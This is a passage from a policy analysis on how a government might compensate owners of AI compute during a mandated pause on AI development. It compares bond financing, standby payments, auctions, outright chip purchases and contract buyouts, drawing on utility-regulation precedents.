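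Compute owners bought their chips knowing that governments might restrict AI, which is a reason not to compensate them for a pause. Owners can reply that a high return compensates them for ordinary business risk, not for an order to switch off a profitable machine. That reply is fair from a company that followed the rules, but weaker from a developer whose own conduct brought on the pause, much as Ameren's breach of clean-air law weakened its claim to recover the costs of its Rush Island coal plant from customers.

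The government could reduce the payment rather than refuse it, as Missouri's commission did when it allowed Liberty only a lender's return on Asbury before the bond sale. If it covered the cluster's depreciation but paid no return, the bill would fall from $5.44 billion to $4 billion, or about $0.52 billion a year. With a 5 percent return, the bill would be $4.9 billion.

Ten-year bonds would outlast a two-year pause by eight years. That is tolerable if the chips sit idle for the full two years, because people often repay a loss long after it happened. It is much harder to defend if the government lifts the pause after six months, because the owner would have lost about $1.4 billion but the payers would still have to repay $5.44 billion.

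The problem is plausible. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that most proposals to limit AI development are meant to be temporary, because broad limits would also give up some of AI's benefits. Nobody can say in advance when the limits would end. Larsen and Dean estimate that their plan would gain about a year. The plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would delay AI smarter than humans in every way until 2040, while companies continue to develop AI slowly.

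The government could hold the bond money in trust, release it every three months, and return whatever was left when the pause ended. Better still, it could sell the bonds after the pause, when it knew the actual loss, as states already do after storms. But owners would need money sooner, so the government would have to pay them during the pause and use the bonds to refinance those payments.

### Standby payments, purchases and contract buyouts

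A standby payment would compensate an owner for each month its chips stayed off and would stop when the pause ended. For the $10 billion cluster, the government would pay about $2.8 billion in the first year and $2.64 billion in the second. If it paid from current revenue, it would avoid the $1.6 billion of interest on the ten-year bonds.

The rate would need to be set carefully, because rental prices greatly overstate the loss. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values lost computing at $2.40 an hour for each H100, the price of renting one at short notice. At that rate, an owner would receive about $42,000 for leaving a chip switched off for two years, more than the roughly $31,000 an H100 cost in 2025. The rental price also covers electricity, buildings and staff, and few owners can rent out every chip every hour. In the cluster example, the loss is only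 about $0.97 an hour for each chip.

An auction could set the price instead. Texas requires large electricity users, including data centers, to be able to cut demand in a grid emergency, and the state can buy reductions competitively, according to Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers*. A government could likewise ask compute owners for the lowest payment they would accept to switch off.

This would work for a voluntary slowdown, but it might pay the wrong owners. The lowest bids would come from owners whose chips were mostly idle anyway. A developer training its best model would ask for the most, so the government could spend a lot without slowing the work it was worried about. In a compulsory pause, owners couldn't refuse, so the government would need to set payments by a fixed formula.

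Buying the chips would cost the government more at first but might cost less overall. If it paid $10 billion for the cluster and sold it two years later for its depreciated value of $6 billion, it would lose about $4.9 billion, including about $0.9 billion in interest. That is less than the owner's $5.44 billion loss because the Treasury borrows at a lower rate than the owner needs to earn. The government would also control the chips, which would make cheating harder, but it would bear the loss if newer chips made them nearly worthless.

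A purchase makes the most sense if the chips will never run again. The Real Artificial Intelligence's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* proposes getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. Under that proposal, a new cluster would be a total loss, like a demolished power plant. Compensating its owner in full over ten years would cost about $1.3 billion a year.

The government could pay to cancel contracts for chips that suppliers haven't yet delivered, which could be much cheaper than paying for finished chips to sit idle. It could base its starting price on existing contracts. For example, Anthropic's 90-day exit from its SpaceXAI deal would cost roughly $9 billion at full delivery, so the government shouldn't pay much more than that to end the deal.

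Amazon's contract gives Anthropic no such exit, so the two sides would have to negotiate. They might fail to agree, as Consumers Energy and Entergy did when Michigan's commission cut $35 million from the Palisades buyout. Cancelling an order does little good if the manufacturer sells the same chips to someone else. The government would have to limit chip production or control who could buy the chips. Otherwise, it could pay one customer to give up chips that another was waiting for.
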